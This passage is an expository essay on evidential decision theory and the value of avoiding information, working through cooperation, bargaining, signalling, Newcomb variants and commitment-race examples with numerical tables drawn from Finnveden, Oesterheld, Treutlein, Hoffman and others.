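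The rule also prevents an agent from using correlation to demand favours. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who would like everyone to follow the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". His reasons for liking this policy don't apply to anyone else. Another player, Dana, would reason in the same way and exempt Dana. Dennis's choice is therefore evidence that the others will make exceptions of themselves, when he wants them to cooperate.

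One might object that EDT uses an agent's conditional probabilities regardless of where they came from. If Alice is convinced, without any explanation, that people who leave letters sealed live among other people who do, she should act on that conviction. Finnveden's assumptions exclude such unexplained convictions, so his condition follows from a view about which correlations an agent like Alice could reasonably believe in, rather than from EDT alone. I find the view plausible for someone who knows exactly why she is leaving her letter sealed, because her reason differs from whatever usually makes people leave letters sealed.

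### Losing an existing partner

Finnveden lists three ways in which Alice's learning something could predictably harm agents with other values. One is that she discovers her bargaining position. Another is that her successor may no longer be correlated with agents she is correlated with now. This is the converse of Dora's case, since Alice loses a correlation that had sustained a useful exchange.

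Oesterheld adapts an example from a game that Douglas Hofstadter ran by post. Each of twenty people sends in a card marked C or D. Sending C earns every other player $2, and sending D earns the sender $5. Each player gets 19 × $2 = $38 if everyone sends C, but only $5 if everyone sends D. So players who think alike have a good reason to send C.

Oesterheld then adds a devious postal worker who predicts the replies almost perfectly. As each player hands over a card, the worker reveals that 18 of the other 19 will defect, and offers the card back. The player's own choice now gives her hardly any evidence about the others, so she changes her C to a D. Nearly all the others defect because they have received similar news. Good news would have been just as harmful, because a player who knew that the others had all cooperated would also gain $5 by defecting. Adapting a phrase of Paul Almond's, Oesterheld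 sums up the lesson as "lack of knowledge is evidential power".

In Oesterheld's story, the players cannot avoid the news. Suppose they could cover their ears, and that those who did would send C and those who listened would send D. Alice gives up $5 by covering her ears. If doing so also raises by d her probability that each of the others does the same, she expects to gain 19 × $2 × d = $38 × d. So she should cover her ears if d is more than about 0.13, and if d is 0.5 she would pay up to $14 for earplugs. The threshold is lower than in the power case because her choice is evidence about nineteen people.

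The postal worker is a predictor, so the story violates the no-prediction assumption. But correlations can also disappear without prediction. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and each owns a different manual on making decisions. At present they think alike and will both pay. Anyone who studies a manual will decide for reasons the other person doesn't share, and will keep the dollar. Alice would get $2 if neither studied, get $3 if only she did, lose $1 if only Bob did, and get nothing if both did. Studying gains her $1 whatever Bob does, but she gets $3 more if he doesn't study, so under EDT she won't study if d(B|A) is more than one third.

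### Knowledge as a weapon

Learning can also make Alice more capable, which is bad for anyone whose values partly conflict with hers. If Bob becomes more capable in the same way, Alice may be worse off. Finnveden wouldn't worry about this unless one of the other problems is also present, so on this view it isn't by itself a reason for two correlated rivals to agree to stay ignorant. If Alice's successor has reason to care about the same values as Alice and to prefer the same deals, she won't harm Bob any more than Alice would have approved of, so making the successor more powerful should be good for Alice.

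A constructed example shows why. Suppose some research would enable Alice to gain $1 by an act that costs Bob $3, and similar research would enable Bob to do the same to her. If her perceived influence is 0.6 and stays there after the research, she will do the research but refrain from the act. Refraining costs her $1, but it is evidence that Bob will refrain too, which is worth 0.6 × $3 = $1.80 to her. She can expect Bob to refrain to the extent that he is like her, and both can then benefit from any peaceful uses of the research.

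If the research also reduced her perceived influence to 0.1, holding back would be worth only 30 cents and she would use the weapon. If Bob changed in the same way, each would end up with $1 − $3 = −$2, so they would then have a reason not to start the research. Finnveden gives the example of a successor who learns how to get out of a deal that Alice had tried to commit herself to. The new capability makes the damage worse, but the successor misuses it only because her incentives have changed.

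Finnveden tentatively concludes that, in cases without prediction, an updateful EDT agent has no reason to avoid evidence as long as her correlations stay the same and she doesn't learn too much about her bargaining position.

### Hirshleifer's outsider

Economists have long known that information can prevent a mutually beneficial trade. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) considers people whose supply of corn depends on which of two states of the world obtains. They don't know which it will be, but they can trade claims to corn in each state. Suppose an outsider knows the state and could announce it before trading opens. Hirshleifer argues that risk-averse people would pay the outsider to say nothing, because an early announcement exposes them to a "distributive risk", the risk of turning out to own the worthless claims.

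An accurate forecast can make two farmers worse off if they hear it before they agree to share their harvests. Suppose that in a wet year the hill farmer harvests 100 sacks and the valley farmer none, and in a dry year the reverse. The two kinds of year are equally likely, and each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks he ends up with. If they agree in advance to share, each is sure of 50 sacks, with a utility of about 7.1. If they will hear the forecast first, whoever learns that he will have a harvest won't share it, so before the forecast each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. A certain 25 sacks would give the same utility, so each farmer would give as many as 25 of his 50 sacks to prevent the forecast.

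Hirshleifer also shows that information can be valuable to one person but worthless to the group as a whole. In his numerical example, where everyone starts with the same claims, a typical person has an expected utility of 9.54 without the forecast. If she alone will receive it, her expected utility rises to 10.21, or to 10.88 if she can also speculate before the news gets out. If everyone will receive it, her expected utility stays at 9.54. Alice's table has the same pattern, except that she ends up worse off when both people look.

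But Hirshleifer's farmers needn't be correlated. A single announcement reaches all of them, so a risk-averse CDT agent would also pay to prevent it. If each farmer could instead read the forecast in private, a CDT farmer would read it. An EDT farmer who thinks his neighbour reasons as he does would treat reading it almost like a public announcement. Another difference is that Hirshleifer's farmers benefit from sharing only because they dislike risk, whereas Alice and Bob are risk-neutral and benefit because each $1 payment produces $3.

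Hirshleifer adds that the argument weakens when people can use the information to produce more. A forecast may tell farmers what to plant, and they would have to weigh that benefit against the added risk. Similarly, if the document also contained advice worth v dollars to Alice, she would read it whenever v exceeded $1.50 × d(B|A) − $0.50. Once the farmers have made their bargain, neither has any reason to fear the forecast.

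### A market in favours

To generalize from cases like these, Finnveden compares evidential cooperation to a market. People enter a room with goods and no money. They can borrow any amount without interest, but must repay it all before they leave. How much someone will pay for an item depends on how much she prefers it to other items and on her bargaining power, which is the market value of the goods she brought. Since everyone must repay what they borrow, nobody can buy without also selling, just as agents in evidential cooperation must do favours as well as receive them.

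In the evidential version, Alice's "goods" are the things she could do for other people's values. Believing she has influence over Bob is like placing a high value on his goods. It makes her more interested in what he does, which gives him more bargaining power.

Now suppose the traders are unsure what the goods are worth and can investigate. Finnveden distinguishes two effects:

- People find out who values each thing most, so it is more likely to go to the right person. Everyone can benefit from this.
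- The market value of what people brought rises or falls, which transfers bargaining power from some to others.

Transfers of power produce no gain on average. If everyone agrees beforehand on the odds, risk-neutral traders are indifferent to such transfers and risk-averse traders dislike them. Suppose investigation would show that Alice's goods are worth either $10 or $30, with equal probability. If Alice is risk-neutral, she values this gamble the same as a certain $20. But if her utility is the square root of her wealth, the gamble has an expected utility of 4.32 and a certain $20 has a utility of 4.47, so she would rather not know. Finnveden thinks the news would probably be neutral even for people who like risk, since they can gamble whenever they want.

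He suggests that traders might do best to fix everyone's bargaining power using present beliefs, then investigate the goods and allocate them based on what they find. He says he hasn't shown this to be optimal and isn't especially confident that it is.

Alice and Bob are risk-neutral and still lose by looking, which seems to conflict with the verdict that such information is neutral for risk-neutral people. But in the room, trade continues after the news. Alice may get worse terms, but then somebody else gets better ones. When Alice and Bob learn who will have power, the deal ends, and they lose the $2 that each payment would have created. Finnveden notes that agents who cooperate evidentially trade in expected benefits, so some deals are possible only while people don't know who they are or what they want. Information about bargaining power is therefore neutral only if everyone can still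 gain from trading after learning it.

### Cooperation with distant agents

Evidential cooperation in large worlds applies these ideas to agents we can never meet or affect. Oesterheld argues that the universe is probably vast enough to contain many such agents who reason as we do. Some will care about what happens here, as we may care about what happens where they are. Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering, and little suffering remains in her part of the universe. She can do one more unit of good by her own values, or 100 units by the values of distant agents who care about art, science or happiness. Choosing the 100 units is evidence that agents elsewhere will do the same for her values when they would give up little by doing so.

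To do this well, she has to know what the others value. Oesterheld thinks evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution can give us at least weak evidence about their values. He also thinks that to get the full gains, everyone should maximize the same weighted sum of the cooperators' utility functions. In terms of the market, learning about other people's values mostly helps goods reach the right buyers.

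Learning about one's own position is harder to assess. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives each agent a "type", which consists of her values and her circumstances. She knows her own type and uses it to estimate how common the others are. With n agents in all, an agent of type t can expect

EU(t) = what she does for her own values + (n − 1) × [the sum, over every type s, of P(s | t) × what an agent of type s does for t's values]

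Here P(s | t) is her probability that a particular other agent is of type s, given that she is of type t. When n is large, almost all the value comes from the sum in brackets, so her gain from a deal depends on what she believes about others once she knows her own type. If she is certain that everyone shares her values, she believes she has no one to trade with.

Treutlein works this out for two types with equal resources and diminishing returns. If returns follow a square root, the gains from trade fall roughly with the square of the probability that another agent belongs to the other type. With logarithmic returns they fall more slowly. The figures below follow from the square-root version when each agent has one unit to spend. They show the value per agent in the rest of the universe:

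| Chance that another agent has the other values | Value without a deal | Value with the best symmetrical deal | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.707 | 41% |
| 25% | 0.750 | 0.791 | 5% |
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |

Agents can still benefit from finding out how common the other values are. Suppose everyone's probability is 25% because they think 50% and 0% equally likely. If nobody investigates, the best deal is worth 0.791. If everybody learns the answer and adjusts the deal, its expected value is the average of 0.707 and 1.000, about 0.854. Both sides learn how much there is to trade and remain in matching positions. Alice's document removed that match because each of them learned from it which side of the deal they were on.

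To set the terms of the deal, Treutlein follows the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in weighting each type by its prior probability. Treutlein finds this reasonable as a way to be fair before agents know their types, since a more likely type can expect to occupy more of the universe. This resembles Finnveden's proposal to fix bargaining power first. The weights determine how the gains are divided, but an agent still won't want the deal if what she knows about herself leaves her with nothing to gain.

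In Treutlein's model, agents can also lose value if learning breaks the correlation between their choices. In one example, each agent can choose a generous act, worth 2 to people of either type, or a selfish one, worth 3 to her own type and nothing to the other. Agents of the same type always choose alike. An agent with ten others, half of whom she expects to share her values, gets 22 if everyone chooses the generous act and 18 if everyone chooses the selfish one. (Treutlein speaks of ten players in all, but the figures fit ten others.) The generous act is worthwhile only if choosing it, rather than the selfish one, raises her probability that the other type is generous by more than 60 percentage points. If both types learned something that pushed this difference below 60 points, everyone would choose the selfish act and get 4 less. More generally, Treutlein proves that once agents regard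 their choices as independent, only the ordinary equilibria of game theory remain. In this model, that means each type pursues only its own values at home.

### Has the correlation already gone?

Alice and Bob want different things, so they have presumably led different lives and seen different evidence. This may already have destroyed the correlation that Alice hopes to preserve. If so, her decision to look is no evidence about whether Bob will look, and she should look.

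This is a serious objection to the claim that such cases are common in everyday life. Oesterheld largely grants it, because people on Earth usually know so much about one another that their own choices give them little further evidence about what others will do, and so applies the argument mainly to distant agents. Treutlein shows that doubting whether others are similar enough has the same effect as believing that there are fewer of them. In the power case, the gap has to exceed 33 percentage points, which is a lot to assume about a stranger with different aims.

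But differences in evidence matter only if they affect the reasoning. Oesterheld points out that two people can receive the same letter in different typefaces, or differ in their skill at basketball, and still be just as strongly correlated when they decide how to answer. The poll that gives Alice a 60% chance of power gives Bob 40%, yet both can still conclude that they should sign. A poll that gives her 70% makes their reasoning diverge, even though both have read it, because it removes her reason to sign and strengthens his. So sharing all their evidence isn't enough to protect the correlation.

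Oesterheld thinks that agents who want very different things can still make correlated decisions about whether to help one another, because a given way of making decisions is compatible with all kinds of goals. If Alice's and Bob's choices were negatively correlated, Alice's decision not to look would be evidence that Bob looks, which would give her a reason to look. Oesterheld doubts that negative correlation is common, since evolution is unlikely to favor agents who reason as others do and then do the reverse. Negative correlation is also mathematically limited, because if agent A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C must always agree. Strong negative correlation between every pair is therefore impossible in a large group, although strong positive correlation is possible.

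Large numbers can also make up for weak correlations. In the postal game, the required influence is $5 divided by $2 times the number of other players. That is 13 percentage points with nineteen others and a quarter of a point with a thousand. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents in the universe aren't correlated with us at all. If a billion remain, and our cooperating makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more cooperators. In a universe of that size, even an agent who has learned something unusual may have many counterparts who have learned the same thing but have different values.

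But not all of them can replace the partners she has lost. If Alice has read that she will have power, the people still most like her have read the same about themselves. There may be many of them, and they may reason exactly as she does, but they have no more reason than she has to keep a deal made for people who didn't know whether they would have power. Avoiding information can help her only before she learns the facts that would give her a reason to leave the deal.

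## Observers who respond to the choice to look

Nobody saw Alice refuse to open the document that named next year's winner. In many situations, somebody would notice, or would already know how people like her behave, and would treat her differently as a result. Such treatment is the last reason for avoiding information in Finnveden's classification.

Signalling comes in two versions. In direct signalling, an observer sees Alice look and reacts, which matters to her whether she follows EDT or CDT. In evidential signalling, nobody sees Alice look, but her looking is evidence that other people like her also look and are seen doing so. This matters to her only if she follows EDT.

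### Looking in a game of Chicken

Alice and a rival drive towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight:

| | Rival swerves | Rival goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 2 each | Alice 1, rival 3 |
| Alice goes straight | Alice 3, rival 1 | 0 each |

Suppose neither driver can see the other's move before choosing. In the game's one symmetric equilibrium, each goes straight half the time. Against a rival who does this, swerving has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and going straight has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, so neither driver can do better by changing strategy.

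Now suppose Alice will see her rival's move before she makes her own, and he knows this. If he swerves, she will go straight, and he will get 1. If he commits to going straight, she will swerve, because that gets her 1 and going straight would get her 0, and he will get 3. So he goes straight and she gets 1. She would give up as much as half a point to avoid seeing his move, provided he knew she wouldn't see it.

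The blindfold's exact value to Alice depends on which equilibrium the drivers would reach without looking. There are also two lopsided equilibria, in which one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves. If Alice expected to be the one who swerves, the blindfold would be worthless to her.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that weakness, including ignorance, can be an advantage in bargaining. For example, a threat works only if it reaches its target, so someone who visibly can't receive messages is hard to threaten.

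### Who knows that she knows

Looking hurts Alice only because her rival knows she is doing it. If he believed she was blindfolded but she could secretly see his move, he would still go straight half the time. She would swerve when he went straight and go straight when he swerved. Her expected payoff would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, compared with 1.5 if she didn't look and 1 if he knew she was looking.

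Abraham Neyman showed in *The Positive Value of Information* (1991) that this pattern is general. Extra information can hurt a player only if other players know that she has it. If they don't know, they behave as they would have anyway, and she can always ignore what she has learned. Good's theorem rests on the same reasoning, but here the other players' conduct is also held fixed.

Morton Kamien, Yair Tauman and Shmuel Zamir examined the value of information in games a year earlier, in *On the Value of Information in a Strategic Conflict*. A standard example from this literature is a guessing game in which both players do worse on average if the first to guess is known to have looked at the answer. Someone draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Alice guesses the colour aloud, and then Bob guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. Otherwise, whoever is right gets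 $6 and the other gets nothing.

If neither has seen the card, Bob names the colour Alice didn't, since an even chance of $6 is better than a certain $2. Each can then expect $3. If Bob knows that Alice has seen the card, he copies her guess, and each gets $2. But if Alice has looked without Bob knowing, she names the right colour, he names the other, and she gets $6.

An EDT agent may have reason to avoid looking even if the other players don't know she has looked, because her looking can still be evidence about how they will play.

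### When nobody sees her

Let R be the bad response. For an EDT agent,

Gain from looking = V − [P(R | she looks) − P(R | she doesn't look)] × C

V is the value the information would have if looking did not change the probability of R, and C is the utility that someone who looks loses if R occurs. An EDT agent avoids the information when the rise in the probability of R, multiplied by C, is greater than V. A CDT agent makes the same comparison but counts only a rise that her looking would cause, which is zero if nobody can react to it.

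To apply this to Chicken, suppose Alice has a hidden mirror that will show her the rival's move in time to respond. He can't detect it tonight, but other drivers like her have owned such mirrors for months, and gossip after each race reveals who used one. A rival goes straight if he has heard about these drivers using their mirrors, and half the time if he hasn't. Alice doesn't know what tonight's rival has heard, but she thinks the other drivers decide about mirrors much as she does. She therefore puts the chance that he has heard about drivers using mirrors at 80% if she uses hers and 20% if she doesn't.

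- If she uses the mirror, she gets 1 against a rival who has heard and 2 on average against one who hasn't, so she can expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2.
- If she leaves the mirror covered, her best plan is to swerve. She gets 1 against a rival who has heard and 1.5 on average against one who hasn't, so she can expect 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.4.

She leaves the mirror covered, and would still do so if it meant losing less than 0.2 points. In the formula, V is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, because the mirror is worth half a point against a rival who hasn't heard and nothing against one who has. If she looks, the probability of the bad response is 0.6 higher, and that response takes 1 point from her, so looking loses her 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points.

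A CDT agent would use the mirror. However likely she thinks it is that the rival has heard the gossip, she gains half a point by using the mirror if he hasn't and loses nothing if he has.

Alice's choice is strong evidence about the other drivers only if she knows little about them. If she had a reliable record of how many drivers like her use their mirrors, her own decision would add almost no evidence, and the gap of 60 percentage points would nearly disappear.

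The other drivers must also have faced the same kind of decision as Alice. A driver whose rival can see her mirror has a good reason not to use it. Alice doesn't have that reason, so her using a mirror in secret is poor evidence about what drivers do in the open. It would be better evidence about drivers who wrongly believed that nobody could see them, but then she should worry that she is making the same mistake, which would be a case of direct signalling. The gossip avoids this difficulty because it arrives only after each race, too late for a driver's current rival to use, and so harms only later drivers.

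This restricts evidential signalling to fairly special circumstances and explains why the no-prediction assumption excludes it. What the rival has heard is correlated with what Alice does, even though he has never observed her or thought about her in particular.

### A predictor who foresees the refusal to look

A predictor can have the same role as the rival who has heard the gossip. In Isaacs and Levinstein's Optional Newcomb, the agent first decides whether to pay the experimenters $1 not to reveal what is in the opaque box. She then makes the usual choice between taking only that box and taking both. The predictor is very reliable about both decisions, and has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box.

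With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, an EDT agent can expect $899,999 if she pays and $101,000 if she doesn't, the same as in Viewcomb with a $1 fee. The predictor's forecast of whether she will pay doesn't change these amounts, but it makes it more plausible that he is also accurate about people who look, because he knows which of them will see the contents before choosing.

According to Isaacs and Levinstein, the agent would most like to keep the dollar and commit her later self to taking one box whatever it sees. So she refuses to look because of what her later self would do, even though the predictor foresees her refusal.

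In a variant of the problem, the predictor ignores the choice of boxes and puts in the million if he expects the agent to pay not to look. If she pays, her later self can take both boxes, and this is no evidence that the million is missing. Paying $1 is then worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 − $1 = $900,999, and looking is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. An EDT agent would pay any fee up to $800,000, even if she trusted her later self completely. A CDT agent would refuse to pay, since the predictor has already acted. In the original version, by contrast, an EDT agent who could bind her later self would not pay the dollar.

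### Racing to commit

In Chicken, Alice's rival wins by committing himself before she moves. She could do the same to him, so each wants to commit first. In his 2019 post *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that this is a general problem for agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they make threats whenever threats benefit them, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. When two such agents play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

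He uses "first" to mean before learning of the others' commitments, not earlier in time. Each agent learns about the others in some order and makes choices along the way. An agent gives in to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses, so it wants to make its own before it learns of anyone else's. This gives both EDT and CDT agents a reason to avoid information, or at least to put off acquiring it.

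The race to commit can leave both drivers worse off. Suppose that each driver can either lock her steering wheel straight ahead now, or wait and find out whether the other has done so. If both lock their wheels, they crash and get 0. If only one does, she gets 3 and the other swerves and gets 1. If both wait, they play the game without seeing each other's moves and can each expect 1.5. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver locks her wheel 60% of the time. Locking is then worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2. Each driver could expect 1.5 if neither had the option to commit in ignorance. With that option, they crash with both wheels locked 36% of the time.

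Correlation can slow the race. If Alice follows EDT and is 80% sure that her rival will choose as she does, locking the wheel is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 to her, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. She therefore waits, and would do so as long as she was more than about 57% sure that he would choose as she does. EDT gives her a reason to find out what her rival has done before she commits, whereas a CDT agent who expected him to wait would lock her wheel.

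But this helps only if the rival reasons as she does. Kokotajlo's main example concerns two artificial agents that both resolve to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other judges fairness by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war. Their decisions to commit may have been highly correlated, but they made them before learning that they disagreed about what is fair.

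Kokotajlo argues that even sensible agents who foresee such disasters will commit sooner than would be best for everyone, because the advantage of committing early will weigh against the benefits of further thought. One might object that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He answers that an artificial agent could make commitments more easily and credibly than a person can, by altering its own code. He says he isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

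Kokotajlo thinks the pressure is greatest among agents who bargain without contact, by working out how the others think. These agents cannot bluff, because the others base their decisions on an agent's actual reasoning. For an EDT agent in this position, working out what a rival has committed to is like using the mirror. It is evidence that a rival who has modelled her knew she would do so and took advantage of it. Becoming updateless may not be an easy way out, since on Kokotajlo's account it amounts to making a great many commitments at once.

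### Cooperating without looking

Observers can also reward people for not looking. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) starts from the observation that we like colleagues who agree at once to proofread a paper, and are wary of those who first ask how long it is. Someone who helps without asking how much work is involved will presumably help when it is a lot.

The "envelope game" is a repeated game between two players, called Alice and Bob here. In each round, Alice receives a sealed envelope with a note inside saying how much she could gain by cheating Bob. The temptation is usually low but occasionally high. She chooses whether to open the envelope, and then cooperates or cheats. Bob sees both choices and decides whether to continue the relationship. If he does, another round follows with probability w.

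Suppose that w is 0.8 and that Alice gets 1 whenever she cooperates. If she always cooperates and Bob never leaves, she can expect five rounds and a total of 5. Cheating gains her 2 in three quarters of the rounds and 10 in the rest. Bob gets 1 when she cooperates and loses 4 when she cheats. He wouldn't want a partner who cooperated only when the temptation was low, because his average payoff per round would be 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25.

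If Bob leaves only when Alice cheats, she will open the envelope and cheat as soon as she finds a 10, which is more than the 5 she can expect from cooperating for good. But suppose he also leaves when he sees her open an envelope. Once she has opened one, the relationship is over whatever she does next, so she might as well cheat, which is worth 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 on average. She does better to leave the envelope sealed and cooperate:

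| What Alice does | What she can expect |
|---|---|
| Never looks and always cooperates | 5 |
| Looks openly and then cheats | 4 |
| Looks in secret and cheats only when she finds a 10 | 8.125 |

As in Chicken, Alice does best by looking secretly and worst by looking openly. In general, cooperation without looking is an equilibrium if the long-run value of the relationship is at least as great as the average temptation. For Alice to cooperate after looking, that value must be at least as great as the highest temptation. Refusing to look works because it keeps her from treating the tempting rounds differently from the others.

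According to Hoffman and colleagues, if there is even a small chance that Alice will open the envelope, Bob does better to respond to whether she looks, because someone who has looked may be about to cheat. This is why he would end a profitable relationship just because she opened it. They also simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread, using 10,000 random starting points for each of 50 values of the reward for cooperating. Cooperation without looking was one of three stable outcomes. In another, one side always cheats and the other nearly always leaves at once, so the model doesn't imply that trust has to develop.

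*Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) uses a later model to show that the idea doesn't require a repeated relationship. In this model, people who don't look signal that a large temptation won't sway them, which makes them more attractive as partners.

The explanation assumes that people can't look secretly. Hoffman and colleagues consider this realistic in at least some settings, because hesitating or asking questions gives a person away. They apply the model to love, taboos and our dislike of politicians who consult pollsters before taking a stand. These applications are suggestive but mostly untested, and Hoffman and colleagues say that some need further research. They do cite an experiment in which people read about someone who returned a lost wallet, and thought better of that person if they read that he or she hadn't hesitated.

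### Experiments on uncalculating cooperation

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the idea with two economic games. In one, participants chose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them before deciding whether to cooperate. In the other, the experimenters measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, the experimenters varied whether others could see how a participant decided.

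Participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. Other people trusted these uncalculating cooperators more than calculating ones, and the uncalculating cooperators did prove more trustworthy. Jordan and colleagues conclude that people cooperate this way to signal trustworthiness, and not merely to save mental effort.

A large replication project has since cast some doubt on the evidence. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate one central result from each of 26 online studies, and found a significant effect in the original direction for 54% of them. The result from Jordan and colleagues did not replicate, as FORRT's atlas of replications also records. The new sample had 1,826 observations, compared with 735 in the original. Holzmeister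 and colleagues chose their sample sizes to give a 90% chance of detecting an effect two thirds as large as the one first reported.

The failed replication leaves the claim that people avoid looking in order to impress observers with less experimental support than it seemed to have in 2016. It doesn't refute the whole paper. Holzmeister and colleagues point out that a replication of one result may not carry over to the others in the same article, and that a failed replication need not differ significantly from the original. The envelope game doesn't depend on these data, because it shows only what would be worth doing if observers paid attention to looking.

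Even if the original findings hold up, they are evidence of direct signalling, not of evidential reasoning. A participant who wants others to trust her and knows they can see her has a good causal reason not to look. If some participants also avoid looking when nobody can see them, habit may explain it. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that people may have learned not to consider whether anyone is watching, so that others can rely on them even when nobody is watching. To detect evidential signalling, an experimenter would have to let people look where nobody could find out, and vary only what they believed about whether others like them were being watched.

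## When an EDT agent wants evidence about correlations

An EDT agent who helps others because their choices correlate with hers has reason to find out how strong the correlation is. If it is weaker than she thinks, she may be giving up more than she gains. Finnveden argues that such agents want this evidence when there are no observers or predictors, and that agents in similar situations seek it much as common sense would suggest. The results are stranger when influence runs in only one direction.

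### A test that both people buy

Alice and Bob can again each pay $1 to send the other $3, so paying is worthwhile for Alice if her perceived influence on Bob is more than one third. This time, neither knows how strong the correlation is. Each can buy a test that shows whether the influence is 0.5 or 0.1. The influence is the same in both directions, and both will see the same result. If the influence is 0.5, paying is worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. If it is 0.1, paying is worth 0.1 × $3 − $1 = −$0.70.

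Let p be the probability that each of them gives to 0.5. Compared with doing nothing, Alice's options are worth

Paying without testing = p × $0.50 − (1 − p) × $0.70

Testing, then paying only if the result is 0.5 = p × $0.50 − the price of the test

| Probability that influence is 0.5 | Paying without testing | Testing first, if the test is free | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$0.46 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
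| 50% | −$0.10 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| 80% | $0.26 | $0.40 | $0.14 |

At 20% and 50%, Alice wouldn't pay Bob without the test, so its value is the chance of discovering a good deal. At 80% she would pay him anyway, and the test is useful because it might save her from a bad deal. If she is uncertain of the result and the two results would lead her to different choices, she will buy the test at a low enough price. If the possible figures were 0.5 and 0.4, she would pay Bob either way and would have no use for the test.

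Alice and Bob see the same result, unlike the copies with calculators. The test also gives either both of them a reason to pay or neither, which was not true of the document that named next year's winner.

### Disagreement about the odds

Alice and Bob may start with different beliefs about what the test will show. In Finnveden's example, Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that the influence is 0.5, and Bob thinks the chance is 50%. The plan to test and pay only if the result is 0.5 is worth 0.1 × $0.50 = $0.05 to Alice and 0.5 × $0.50 = $0.25 to Bob, before subtracting the price of the test. If the test costs 3 cents, they both buy it. If it costs 10 cents, only Bob could gain, and Finnveden thinks buying it would then no longer be an analogous act for the two of them. Bob couldn't treat his purchase as evidence that Alice would buy the test too.

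However, they can often do better by betting on the result. Suppose Alice still pays when the result is 0.5, but Bob pays when it is 0.1. Alice expects to gain

0.9 × 0.1 × $3 − 0.1 × $1 = $0.17

which is more than the 5 cents she expected before. Bob pays in exactly the case where her influence on him is weak, but she thinks that case is nine times as likely as the other. Bob expects to gain 0.5 × 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.25, the same as before. If he were 60% confident in 0.5, the bet would be worth $0.50 to him and the ordinary deal only $0.30, so both of them would prefer the bet.

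Finnveden finds this a bit weird but not new, since people with different beliefs can bet on anything, and those with wrong beliefs will lose money. He also suspects that Alice and Bob would need different priors, not just different evidence. According to Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, people who share a prior can't keep disagreeing once their opinions are common knowledge.

### Unequal influence

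Alice's influence on Bob may also differ from his on her. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden considers a case where Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any amount to her dollar for dollar. If each has an influence of 0.5 on the other, Bob might send $2.33. Alice then expects to gain 0.5 × $2.33 − $1, and Bob expects to gain 0.5 × $5 − $2.33, which is about 17 cents each.

To find out when any such deal exists, let each person's "leverage" be the amount the other gains for each dollar he or she gives up. Alice gains from a deal if her influence times what she might receive is more than what she gives up, and likewise for Bob. Multiplying these two conditions together makes the size of Bob's contribution cancel out. What remains is that, as long as one of them can scale a contribution up or down, they can find a deal that suits both exactly when

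d(B|A) × d(A|B) × Alice's leverage × Bob's leverage > 1

Here the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25. If Bob's influence on Alice fell to 0.3, the product would be 0.75 and there would be no deal, even though Alice's influence on Bob hadn't changed. So Alice has to care about how much influence Bob thinks he has on her. If he thinks he has very little, he has no reason to help her, and her helping him is no evidence that he will.

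### Helping someone you can't influence

With three people, an EDT agent may have reason to help someone over whom she has no influence at all. Finnveden puts Alice, Bob and Carol in a circle. Each has two buttons, which cost $1 each to press and send $3 to one of the other two. Alice believes that she influences Bob, Bob believes that he influences Carol, and Carol believes that she influences Alice:

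d(B|A) = d(C|B) = d(A|C) = 0.5

d(A|B) = d(B|C) = d(C|A) = 0

(Finnveden's own list gives d(C|A) both values, but 0.5 is clearly meant for d(C|B).)

Alice wants Bob to help her. The analogous act for Alice is to help Carol, because Carol stands to Alice as Alice stands to Bob. If Alice instead helps Bob, the person she can influence, this is evidence that Bob helps Carol, the person he can influence, and Alice gains nothing.

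| Alice sends $3 to | Bob's analogous act | Value to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, whom she influences | Sends $3 to Carol | −$1 |
| Carol, who influences her | Sends $3 to Alice | 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 |
| Both | Sends $3 to both | 0.5 × $3 − $2 = −$0.50 |

Bob and Carol reason the same way, so everyone sends $3 to the person who can influence them, receives $3 from the person they can influence, and ends up $2 richer. Carol never repays Alice, and Alice doesn't expect her to.

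The circle has to be closed. If Carol had no influence on Alice, she would have no reason to help Bob, since doing so wouldn't be evidence that anyone helps her. Bob's helping Alice would then not be evidence that Carol helps him, so he would have no reason to help Alice, and Alice would in turn have no reason to help Carol. Finnveden notes that Oesterheld had found very similar patterns among agents who can each benefit only some of the others.

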